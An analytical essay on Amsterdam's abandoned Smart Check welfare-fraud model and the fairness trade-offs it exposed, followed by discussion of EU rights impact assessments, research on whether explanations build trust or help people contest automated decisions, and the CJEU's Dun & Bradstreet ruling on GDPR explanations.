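When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to an investigator. The investigator can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit her home. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and the applicant's payments may be late in the meantime. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors by having Smart Check take over the caseworker's first screening.

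Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that scores each feature using a separate curve and adds up the scores. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. If the total was above 0.56, the application went to an investigator. Anyone with the curves and the threshold could therefore work out the result.

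The threshold was harder to interpret. A cut-off of 0.56 would have meant treating a needless investigation as about 1.3 times as bad as a missed error (0.56/0.44 ≈ 1.27) only if the scores had been accurate probabilities. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data tends to score ordinary applicants too high. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

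### The benefit recipients object

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on welfare. In late 2021, city staff took its members through Smart Check's purpose, data and bias tests. In March 2022 the Council told the city to stop. The project history on openresearch.amsterdam records three objections:

- Treating an applicant's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory.
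- Processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate. The Council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.
- The city was using algorithms on people's data without transparency or democratic control.

The city dropped age and some other features and continued the project. This addressed the complaint about age, but no choice of features could have addressed the complaint that the whole project was disproportionate. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Council, told the Pulitzer Center reporters that everyone on it had been against the project.

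### From one bias to the opposite

The city first tried the model on applications it had received between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch nationals.

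To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training, a technique called *reweighting*. Suppose that 60 of 100 past cases involving non-Western applicants carry the label "investigation worthy". If each of those counts as 5/6 of a case and each of the other 40 as 5/4, the group is evenly split, 50 to 50. The model is then less likely to treat traits common in that group as grounds for investigation. In Amsterdam, reweighting removed most of the difference between Western and non-Western applicants. The city did not try to correct other differences.

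The city then ran a pilot with nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The model led to more investigations, not fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking the right applications to investigate. It was also now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch than non-Dutch applicants. In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. By the city's rough estimate, the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

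Even these results are in dispute. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports points out that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker results from the same months to compare it with. Publishing the model couldn't provide those missing results.

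### Four ways to compare the errors

Lighthouse Reports compared the first model's results for non-Dutch and Dutch applicants on four measures. In the table, "blameless" means the application didn't warrant investigation.

| Measure | What it asks | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group did the model flag? | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | What share of the flagged people were blameless? | 33.33% | 39.60% |
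| False positive rate | What share of the blameless people did the model flag? | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group was blameless but flagged? | 17.68% | 13.70% |

Most of these figures are worse for non-Dutch applicants. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the model flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. But the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged applicants who had done nothing wrong, is higher for Dutch applicants.

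The two groups also differed in how many applications warranted investigation, known as the *base rate*. The blameless people whom the model flagged made up 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of the blameless ones. So 17.68/43.88, or 40.3%, of non-Dutch applicants were blameless, and the base rate was 59.7%. For Dutch applicants, 13.70/25.86 gives 53.0% blameless and a base rate of 47.0%. Both rates are so high that the figures probably come from the past investigations, not from ordinary applications. Scaled up to 10,000 people in each group, they look like this:

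| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted investigation, flagged | 3,536 | 2,088 |
| Warranted investigation, not flagged | 2,435 | 2,614 |
| Blameless, flagged | 1,768 | 1,370 |
| Blameless, not flagged | 2,261 | 3,928 |

In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used a simple identity to show why such measures conflict:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × TPR

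Here *p* is the base rate, *FPR* is the false positive rate and *FDR* is the false discovery rate. *TPR*, the true positive rate, is the share of applications warranting investigation that the model flags.

The non-Dutch figures show where the identity comes from. The model flagged 3,536 (59.2%) of the 5,971 people whose applications warranted investigation. A third of its flags were wrong, or one for every two correct flags, so it also flagged 1,768 (43.9%) of the 4,029 people whose applications did not warrant investigation.

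If the city improved the model until it did as well with Dutch applicants as with non-Dutch ones, it would flag 59.2% of the Dutch applications that warranted investigation, and a third of its flags would be wrong. It would correctly flag about 2,785 Dutch applicants and wrongly flag about 1,392. Since 5,298 Dutch applicants were blameless, their false positive rate would be 26.3%, far below the 43.9% for non-Dutch applicants. The model would find errors equally well in both groups and its flags would be equally reliable, but a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still be much more likely to be investigated.

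The same conflict affects the measures in the first table. If the model flagged the same share of each group, and the same share of those flags were wrong, it would wrongly flag the same number of people out of each 10,000. But there are fewer blameless people among the non-Dutch applicants, so each of them would be more likely to be one of those wrongly flagged. The exceptions are groups with equal base rates and a model that never flags a blameless person. (If a model flags nobody, its false discovery rate is undefined.)

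Chouldechova's identity rules out equality on every measure, but several gaps can still shrink together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the trade-off when it says that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. For instance, a better model for Dutch applicants might flag 45% of them and be wrong about 36% of those. Their false positive rate would then be 30.6%, and all the gaps in the first table would be smaller, though more blameless Dutch people would face an investigation than before.

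The arithmetic also depends on the labels being correct. If caseworkers had been too quick to label non-Dutch applicants' files "investigation worthy", the true base rates might have been closer together or even equal. Some of the 3,536 flags counted as correct would then have been mistakes too.

### What the city chose, and who bore the cost

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that measure too narrowly focused on efficiency. The argument is reasonable and has the advantage of starting from the harm to applicants.

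But it doesn't treat blameless people equally. If the city had got the false positive share to 15% in both groups, with the base rates above, the model would have flagged 37% of blameless non-Dutch applicants (15/40.3) and 28% of blameless Dutch ones (15/53.0). A non-Dutch applicant who had filled in her forms correctly could fairly complain that other non-Dutch people's mistakes had raised her risk of being investigated.

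A lottery fails the city's test as well. If the city investigated a random 40% of both groups, every blameless person would face the same 40% risk. Yet the false positive share would be 21.2% for Dutch applicants and 16.1% for non-Dutch ones, simply because more of the Dutch applicants were blameless. The false discovery rate would be higher for Dutch applicants too, at 53.0% against 40.3%. Few people would call the lottery biased against the Dutch. A difference on one of these measures therefore isn't enough to show unfair treatment, and someone has to argue for the measure that matters. (In this example, the choice between the false positive share and the false positive rate makes a big difference because the base rates are so high. It would matter much less if only a few per cent of applications warranted investigation.)

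Reweighting made other disparities worse. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The first model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and reweighting widened this difference. The city told the reporters that its bias analysis hadn't covered whether applicants had children, so it traded the interests of parents against those of migrants without noticing.

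Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had similarly warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The number of possible subgroups grows quickly as characteristics are combined, and the smaller a subgroup is, the harder it is to tell bias from chance.

Stopping the project also had a drawback, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whose screening the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". He has a point, since many of de Zwart's objections apply to caseworkers too. Van der Vliet, who said the Council had always considered the existing system discriminatory, would presumably agree with Berkers about the caseworkers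 but still not want the model back.

### Why seeing the rule may not be enough

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that seeing inside a system isn't enough to govern it. Disclosure may have no effect if its recipients have no power to demand changes. It can also shift the work of oversight onto people who lack the time or training for it. And someone can look at a system's parts without understanding how they behave together. Ananny and Crawford would rather examine the people, institutions and software together than just the code.

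The Participation Council's experience largely fits this argument. Its members saw the model and objected, and they got some features removed, but they had no power to stop it. Amsterdam's public record of the model is also limited. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists its expected advantages, such as treating groups more equally than before, and gives no results from the pilot. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after Groot Wassink ended the pilot.

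In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguish a model that is too complicated to understand from one whose rule people can read but can't make sense of. A readable model solves only the problem of complexity. People will then judge the rule by whether they can think of a believable story for it, which may lead them to accept a bad rule or reject a good one. To defend the rule, the developers also need to explain how they arrived at it, including why they chose to predict that outcome and use those data.

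Suppose Smart Check's curve raised an applicant's score for each extra address. Two readers could both understand the curve perfectly and still disagree about the reason for it. One might think that people who move often are hiding something, and the other that poor people get evicted more. To choose between these explanations, they would need to know how caseworkers had labelled the past cases, and whether they had been suspicious of people with many addresses.

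The most sweeping objection comes from *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan. They examine the use of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals in order to make decisions about them. Their eight case studies include COMPAS. They argue that these systems fail by their developers' own standards of accuracy, efficiency and fairness, for reasons that redesign can't easily fix. For example:

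- A good prediction may not show which decision would help.
- The recorded outcome may differ from what the institution cares about.
- The people in the training data may differ from those the model is used on.
- Adjusting the algorithm can't repair every difference in performance between groups.
- Some social outcomes may simply be hard to predict.

They conclude that developers should have to show that such a system isn't harmful before anyone uses it.

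Smart Check had several of these problems. Its labels recorded caseworkers' suspicions, and its training cases were unlike ordinary applications. But the objection is weaker for Smart Check than for a ten-year loan. Any error was already in the application when the model scored it, so no one had to predict the applicant's future, and an investigator could check the answer within weeks.

Avoiding prediction also has drawbacks. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every welfare applicant's home, which avoided singling anyone out but intruded on everyone. Random checks would intrude on fewer people but miss more errors. If caseworkers choose whom to investigate, they are also predicting, less consistently than a model and usually without anyone measuring their mistakes.

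A defender of openness can also say that without it, nobody outside Amsterdam would have known about any of this. Lighthouse Reports had spent more than a year fighting for similar material in other investigations. Rotterdam told Lighthouse's reporters that it had never tested whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency confirmed it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam's critics could argue about the right measure because the city had counted its errors and let others see them.

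This seems right, but reading the model wasn't enough to find the trade-off. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' results, so the reporters wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it knows of no earlier arrangement of this kind. The totals revealed the disadvantage to parents, which nobody could have calculated from the 15 curves alone. Someone with the same totals for a neural network could have done the same arithmetic without understanding the network.

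Readability also helped because the city could list the model's features, which let the Participation Council object to age as a risk factor and get it removed. The list gave recipients something specific to dispute. Outsiders could see whom the errors affected because the city was also open about the results. The EU's rights agency, FRA (2025), likewise warns that even less complex systems can contain biases.

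### Who may choose the trade-off?

Amsterdam officials had been working on Smart Check since 2019. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, learned about it in March 2023, the month the city had set for the pilot to begin. She felt that the council was "being informed" and not asked to vote. She said that questions such as what counts as bias are "where politics comes in, or ethics".

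There is a good case for having elected representatives choose the measure, because deciding whether to protect blameless applicants equally or to spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups means deciding who will suffer. Statistical skill doesn't give anyone the authority to do that. Councillors also don't need much statistics to compare the numbers of blameless people a model would flag out of every 10,000.

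But a majority may choose whatever burdens it least. People without Dutch nationality can't vote in Dutch parliamentary elections, so national politicians lose few votes over a measure that burdens them. A vote therefore needs limits, such as a court-enforced ban on discrimination. Several measures may still be lawful within those limits, and the vote can settle which to use.

It is unclear how much the Dutch legislature has to decide. Çapkurt (2025) explains in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* that European data protection law bans certain decisions based solely on profiling unless a national law allows them with safeguards. Dutch lawmakers deliberately created no general exception for profiling and wanted a specific statute for each area. In 2024 the government's lawyers advised that selecting someone for an extra check based on a risk profile probably fell under the ban. No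 area had such a statute, so the advice threatened risk profiling throughout the government.

The Dutch data protection authority then took a more permissive view. It said agencies could profile without a specific statute if they met five conditions, among them testing for discrimination, giving people enough information about the profiling and meaningfully involving a human before the profiling had consequences. The cabinet accepted this advice, which Çapkurt considers questionable. Under these conditions, officials may be able to choose the fairness measure themselves, because they must test for discrimination but parliament hasn't said how to measure it.

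Consulting the people affected can reveal harms that officials and politicians overlook. But the city was free to ignore the Participation Council's main advice. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Council would ever have approved the project and thought there was "too much emotion" in the group. Even if he was right, consultation can only improve the details of a project if officials will go ahead whatever the answer. Giving recipients a veto would also be hard to defend, because taxpayers have a stake in who gets benefits too.

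The Council no longer exists. On 24 January 2024, the city council repealed the ordinance that founded it, after an evaluation found that the system wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The city planned a replacement and said it would consult organisations representing recipients in the meantime. The city's official notice does not connect the repeal with Smart Check.

### Assessing the effect on rights

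The EU's AI Act will require some organisations to assess in advance how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) says these include public bodies, private companies that deliver public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or assessing insurance risks. It describes the process as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting a completed form. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* says the duty begins on 2 December 2027. The Commission presented a draft of the form on 16 November 2026, and the public can comment until 15 January 2027.

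Consultation may remain optional. *Unlocking Ethical AI*, a page by the law firm Timelex, says the rules encourage public-sector users to consult affected groups. ENNHRI (2025), a network of national human rights institutions, wants meaningful engagement to be required throughout the assessment.

A separate method from within the Commission deals more directly with trade-offs. Mantelero (2026) set it out in May in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, for researchers seeking EU funding. It isn't official EU guidance. According to Rijo (2026) in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the method rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating reflects how likely and severe the harm is, how many people are exposed to it and how hard the damage is to repair. The method doesn't turn the ratings into numbers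 or average them across rights.

Averaging can hide a serious harm. Suppose a welfare model poses a low risk to privacy, a low risk to freedom of expression and a very high risk to equal treatment. If low counts as 1 and very high as 4, the average is 2, or "medium". But a low risk to freedom of expression does not help people who are discriminated against. If each risk is rated separately, the very high risk stays visible, and whoever approves the system has to accept or reject that risk openly.

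But Amsterdam's hardest choice arose within a single right, equal treatment. The city had to decide whether to equalise the false positive rate or the false positive share, and whether to put migrants, parents or women first. Rating equal treatment "high" wouldn't have settled either question. According to the Algorithm Register, the city had carried out a human rights assessment, a data protection assessment and several other reviews. It still ended up with a model that put parents at a disadvantage.

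ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) warns against reducing the new assessments to a checklist. That would be harder if the form required each group's error rates on several measures, the measure the organisation chose, its reasons and the name of the person or body that approved the choice. Amsterdam could have filled in much of that form before its pilot, but it would have had to leave the row for parents blank until someone counted them.

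## Do explanations help people accept or contest decisions?

A rights assessment takes place before an organisation starts using a model, but most people learn about the model only after it has contributed to a decision against them. An explanation might then persuade them to accept the decision or help them show that it is wrong. The same explanation can do one of these well and the other badly.

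### Explanations and trust

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some were told how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the average answers on seven-point scales.

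| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

The researchers attribute 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to people feeling respected. The effect is large, but even with explanations, average confidence in the process's reliability was only just above the middle of the scale, and people still leaned towards appealing.

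Decisions by public officials show a similar but less consistent pattern. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) compared making an algorithm accessible to outsiders with explaining its decisions. The study used two scenarios, a denied visa, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have a lot. Explanations increased trust more than access did, and some of the extra trust extended to the official, but the effects differed between the scenarios. FORRT's entry on the study, in an atlas of replication studies, lists one replication attempt, by Fang and colleagues in 2025. They also found that explanations increased trust, but in their study access mattered too.

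Other features of a procedure can make it seem fairer. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court* found that people consider human judges fairer than AI judges, but that the gap narrows if the AI judge holds a hearing or gives decisions that are easier to interpret. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), a study with 7,651 participants, found that at least part of the gap disappears when a human reviews an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. Human review may therefore reassure people even if the reviewer would follow bad advice, as many participants in the hiring and lending experiments did.

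*Algorithmic governance* (2025), a study of child protection decisions in a Nordic country, found that transparency and human discretion both increased perceived legitimacy, with larger effects among public administrators than among citizens. This is slightly worrying because administrators are the people who would have to notice if such a system went wrong.

### Empty and misleading reasons

In an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978, a researcher with five pages to copy asked people at a photocopier to let her go first. When she gave no reason, 60% agreed. When she said she was in a rush, 94% agreed. When she said she had to make copies, which is true of anyone at a photocopier, 93% agreed.

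With 20 pages, only 24% agreed when she gave the empty reason, the same as when she gave no reason, while 42% agreed when she said she was in a rush. People seem to pay more attention to a reason when more is at stake, so someone who has just lost a court case may be harder to satisfy with an empty one.

In a 2019 study by Malin Eiband and colleagues, people trusted a nutrition app about as much when its explanations contained no information as when they were real. The study had only 30 participants, though, and choosing a meal isn't a serious matter. In 2020, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani studied a more serious decision, whether to grant bail. They showed people with legal training a model that relied on race and gender, along with explanations that closely matched its outputs but mentioned neither. The explanations made the participants much more willing to trust the model.

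The Dublin participants' trust rose even though they only imagined their rulings and there was no real ruling for an explanation to describe accurately or inaccurately.

### What trust can and can't establish

Suppose two courts use AI. One gives faithful explanations and the other invents plausible ones, but both score 4.22 for reliability. No one could tell from the scores which court gives the faithful explanations. Higher trust therefore isn't evidence of normative legitimacy, which depends partly on things that differ between the two courts, such as whether people can find out how the court treated them.

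The drop in appeals could be harmful. Suppose explanations reduce the share of people who appeal a court's adverse rulings from 50% to 40%. If 100 of the rulings are wrong, and the people who received them are as easily persuaded as everyone else, 40 of them appeal instead of 50, and ten more mistakes go unchallenged. The explanations would help if they mainly discouraged people whose rulings were correct, but an experiment with imaginary rulings can't show whether they do.

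Courts still have good reason to care about being trusted, because they can't force everyone to comply and people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. In an experiment on judicial procedures, Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) found that people who experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest the ruling. The effect on trust was weaker, and not statistically significant, among people who strongly attributed their result to outside causes.

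If a court decides well but nobody trusts it, a clear, honest explanation is a reasonable way to build trust. But the court can't use that trust as evidence that it decides well. Trust may also have little to do with the procedure. *AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026) studied how people perceive the allocation of university topics, and found that their perceptions depended on whether the result was favourable, not on whether AI had made the decision.

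### Changing the applicant or changing the decision

*Recourse* means steps a person can take to get a different decision next time. *Contestability* is their ability to show that a decision is wrong and have it changed. A lender offers an applicant recourse when it tells her that she would have received a loan with an income of 31,000. But if the lender refused her because it had confused her with someone else, following this advice would mean she had to earn more money to make up for the lender's mistake.

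Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the usual explanations are poor tools for contesting a decision. They trained a decision tree on 800 German loan records and tested it on another 200. The tree refused one applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME, an explanation method, also indicated that asking for more money improved the applicant's chances.

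This objection shows only that one of the two decisions is wrong, even if very similar applicants should get the same decision and asking for a larger loan shouldn't help. Perhaps the applicant was a bad risk at either amount, in which case the refusal was correct and the approval at 1,382 was the mistake.

The LIME result proves even less. It suggests that the model's estimated probability is wrong for some similar application, but a wrong estimate doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. If the true chance of repayment is 55%, the model estimates 90%, and the approval threshold is 50%, the lender should approve the loan either way. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a similar result for anchors, the simple rules that nearly always go with the same decision. If an anchor conflicts with a sound belief about who deserves a loan, the model's mistake may concern a different applicant with similar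 details.

Their tree was unusually bad. It classified about 68% of the test cases correctly, while 70% of the applicants in the data were good risks, so approving everyone would have worked slightly better. Discovering the jump at 1,382 would be a good reason to stop using the tree, even though it doesn't show that this applicant should have received the loan.

Huang and Grote require less evidence for contestability. They distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and require only the former. An applicant who could show a lender that asking for 38 more would have got her the loan should get a review. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that errors on nearby cases can be a starting point, but consider them a weak signal because most models make errors somewhere. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much an applicant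 has to prove than about what counterfactuals show.

### One refusal, four possible errors

Nora earns 28,000 and applies for a loan. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repayment is above 5/6, or about 83%. Its model gives Nora 78%, so the lender refuses her and tells her in writing that she would have got the loan with an income of 31,000. That statement is true of the model, and it would still be true if any one of the following four errors had occurred.

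Suppose the lender's records show a debt that Nora has already paid off, and that without it the model would give her 86%. To find the mistake, she needs to see the data the lender used. Some of it may come from sources she has never dealt with, such as public records about another person with the same name. Once she proves the mistake, the lender has little basis to object, because it would have to reject its own model's output for the corrected application.

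Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual explanation could reveal this error by chance. If the bank told her that a lower ratio would have got her the mortgage, she might notice that hers was already lower. A counterfactual about anything else would not point her to the error. Huang and Grote recommend asking applicants to check their records instead.

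Now suppose the records are correct but incomplete. Nora missed two payments because she was in hospital. Of applicants with her recorded details, 78% repay, but of those who missed payments because of a hospital stay, 95% do. No explanation of the model would mention this, because the model has no information about hospital stays. To contest the decision, Nora has to know that the missed payments counted against her, and the lender has to accept new evidence and have someone assess it.

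Freiesleben and colleagues call this *overruling evidence*. They offer a proof that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, but in general it works only for a threshold of 1/2. Suppose 84 out of 100 similar applicants would repay. Nora's lender approves them all and makes 16 mistakes. New evidence then splits them into two groups of 50, with 40 who would repay in the first and 44 in the second. The lender now refuses the first group and approves the second, making 40 + 6 = 46 mistakes. Its losses still fall from 80 to 70, counting a missed customer as 1 and a bad loan as 5. The lender therefore has its own reason to consider more evidence, though in this case it refuses loans to 40 people who would have repaid.

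Counterfactuals can help people find out which facts to submit. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that the model would not have predicted this if he weren't vegan. Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He can therefore object that the usual link between vegan diets and iron deficiency doesn't apply to him. His objection is a good reason to review the prediction, which may still be right because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue.

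The third possible error is an unlawful criterion. Suppose the model would have approved Nora if her file had differed only in listing another religion. Huang and Grote argue that she should be able to rely on this fact even if a higher income would also have led to approval and been a smaller change. But an explanation meant for recourse would leave it out, because recourse concerns things she can change and the law mostly protects traits she can't easily change.

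Nora may also need to test changing several traits at once. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, yet accept a white man with the same file. With five yes-or-no traits, there are 31 possible combinations of changes (2⁵ − 1). A lender that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose is unlikely to disclose one that damages its case. If the model uses postcode as a stand-in for religion, changing the religion in Nora's file won't change the result, so someone will have to compare results across many applicants.

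Finally, the prediction may be unreliable even when the data are right and the criteria are lawful. Suppose the lender trains 100 models that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used in training. The models are about equally accurate, but 60 refuse Nora and 40 approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong.

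Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell applicants about such disagreement, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. If Nora is a bad risk, all 60 refusals are correct, so the disagreement doesn't mean her refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong. But the lender would have no good reason to prefer the model that refused her, which seems a strong ground for reviewing the decision. Agreement among the models would be less informative, since 100 models trained on the same flawed records can all make the same mistake.

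### Letting applicants ask the questions

Both papers propose letting applicants test their own changes on the model. Nora could remove the paid-off debt or change her religion in the model's input and see whether the result changed. This wouldn't help with the hospital stay, which the model can't take into account, or with the disagreement among models, because she would be testing only one of them.

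Huang and Grote would limit the number of questions, because someone who asks enough can reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. With ten questions, Nora couldn't test all 31 combinations of traits. She also might not know what to ask, so they suggest providing case workers who know the model, the law and previous complaints.

Freiesleben and colleagues concede that lenders may find it burdensome to train extra models and respond to new evidence, but they reply that if an organisation can't help people contest its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate them. Their proposals also assume that the lender wants to find the good borrowers it has missed. They leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate when the lender doesn't want to reopen the case.

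### Showing the explanations to legal experts

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked specialists in European data protection law to assess explanations of loan refusals. The researchers contacted about thirty experts, received nine usable questionnaires and conducted six interviews. The experts played legal advisers to a fictional bank. The explanations concerned a real model, a collection of decision trees trained on German loan records, which was right about 81.5% of the time.

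Every expert saw a chart of the features that mattered most to the model overall, according to SHAP. Each also saw two of three explanations of the individual refusal: a SHAP chart, a table of similar applications that the model would have approved, and a pair of rules, one leading to refusal and one to approval. The experts found the explanations, which the bank would have sent to ordinary customers, hard to understand and lacking in information.

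The individual explanations came with the customer's recorded details, so a customer could have noticed incorrect data. The material did not show whether other, equally good models would have made the same decision.

The experts assessed explanations for two customers. The model had correctly classed one as high risk and wrongly refused the other. The experts' answers differed little between the two. This is weak evidence because only nine people took part, but it fits the argument that such explanations do little to help people tell mistaken refusals from sound ones.

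State and colleagues couldn't conclude that any of the explanation methods complied with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The experts' views on whether an explanation complied were closely connected to whether it would let a customer exercise her rights, including the right to contest the decision.

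## What must an explanation contain under European law?

The nine experts had only a short phrase to judge the explanations by in the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. The phrase was ambiguous, but on 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, ruled that an explanation must be both faithful to the model and understandable to an ordinary customer.

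### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating business Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

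The score she received indicated very good credit. The phone company had evidently acted on a different result, so the explanation, however easy to read, did not describe the calculation that lost her the contract.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had told her too little. The company told her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, declined to do so. CK sued again. This time the Vienna court appointed an expert, who said she needed at least four things:

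- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the formula gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data get the same value

With all four, CK could have derived the score herself. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, which would have let her check whether the company really used that rule. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

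### Faithful and intelligible, but not derivable

The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest an automated decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how it reached the result behind the refusal. If there really were two results, it also had to explain why they differed.

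The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. Citing a reason that did not affect the score would not meet this requirement, even if that reason would have justified the refusal.

The explanation must also be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. Sending CK a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation wouldn't meet this requirement. The company can't plead that its model is too complicated to explain. The explanation only has to let CK understand which of her data the company used and how, and the ruling doesn't entitle her to enough information to calculate the score.

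The CJEU added that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of "the extent to which" a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. This fits poorly with the rest of the ruling, because a counterfactual can be true without revealing much about the procedure. The letter naming an income of 30,000, for example, was true of two very different models. The phrase "the extent to which" might require more than a single figure, such as the results across a range of incomes. A lender that states only the smallest change that would have led to approval is probably taking a legal risk.

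The judgment doesn't mention LIME, SHAP or any other explanation method. A simple formula that only roughly matches the model looks hard to defend, since the lender never applied that formula to anybody. SHAP values at least come from the model, but a chart of them alone doesn't describe a procedure or show the customer which comparison population the lender chose.

The Vienna court had also worried that a company could give false information if nobody could check it. The CJEU didn't give CK a general right to check it himself or herself. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that the GDPR doesn't allow a rule like Austria's, which normally denied people access whenever trade secrets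 were at stake.

This is a reasonable compromise, because an authority can compare the explanation with the real calculation without publishing the formula. But it works only if the authority has enough staff to do this and the company claims trade secrecy. If a company sends a plausible but false explanation and never mentions trade secrets, the authority has no reason to check it.

### When is a score itself a decision?

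CK's right depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards.

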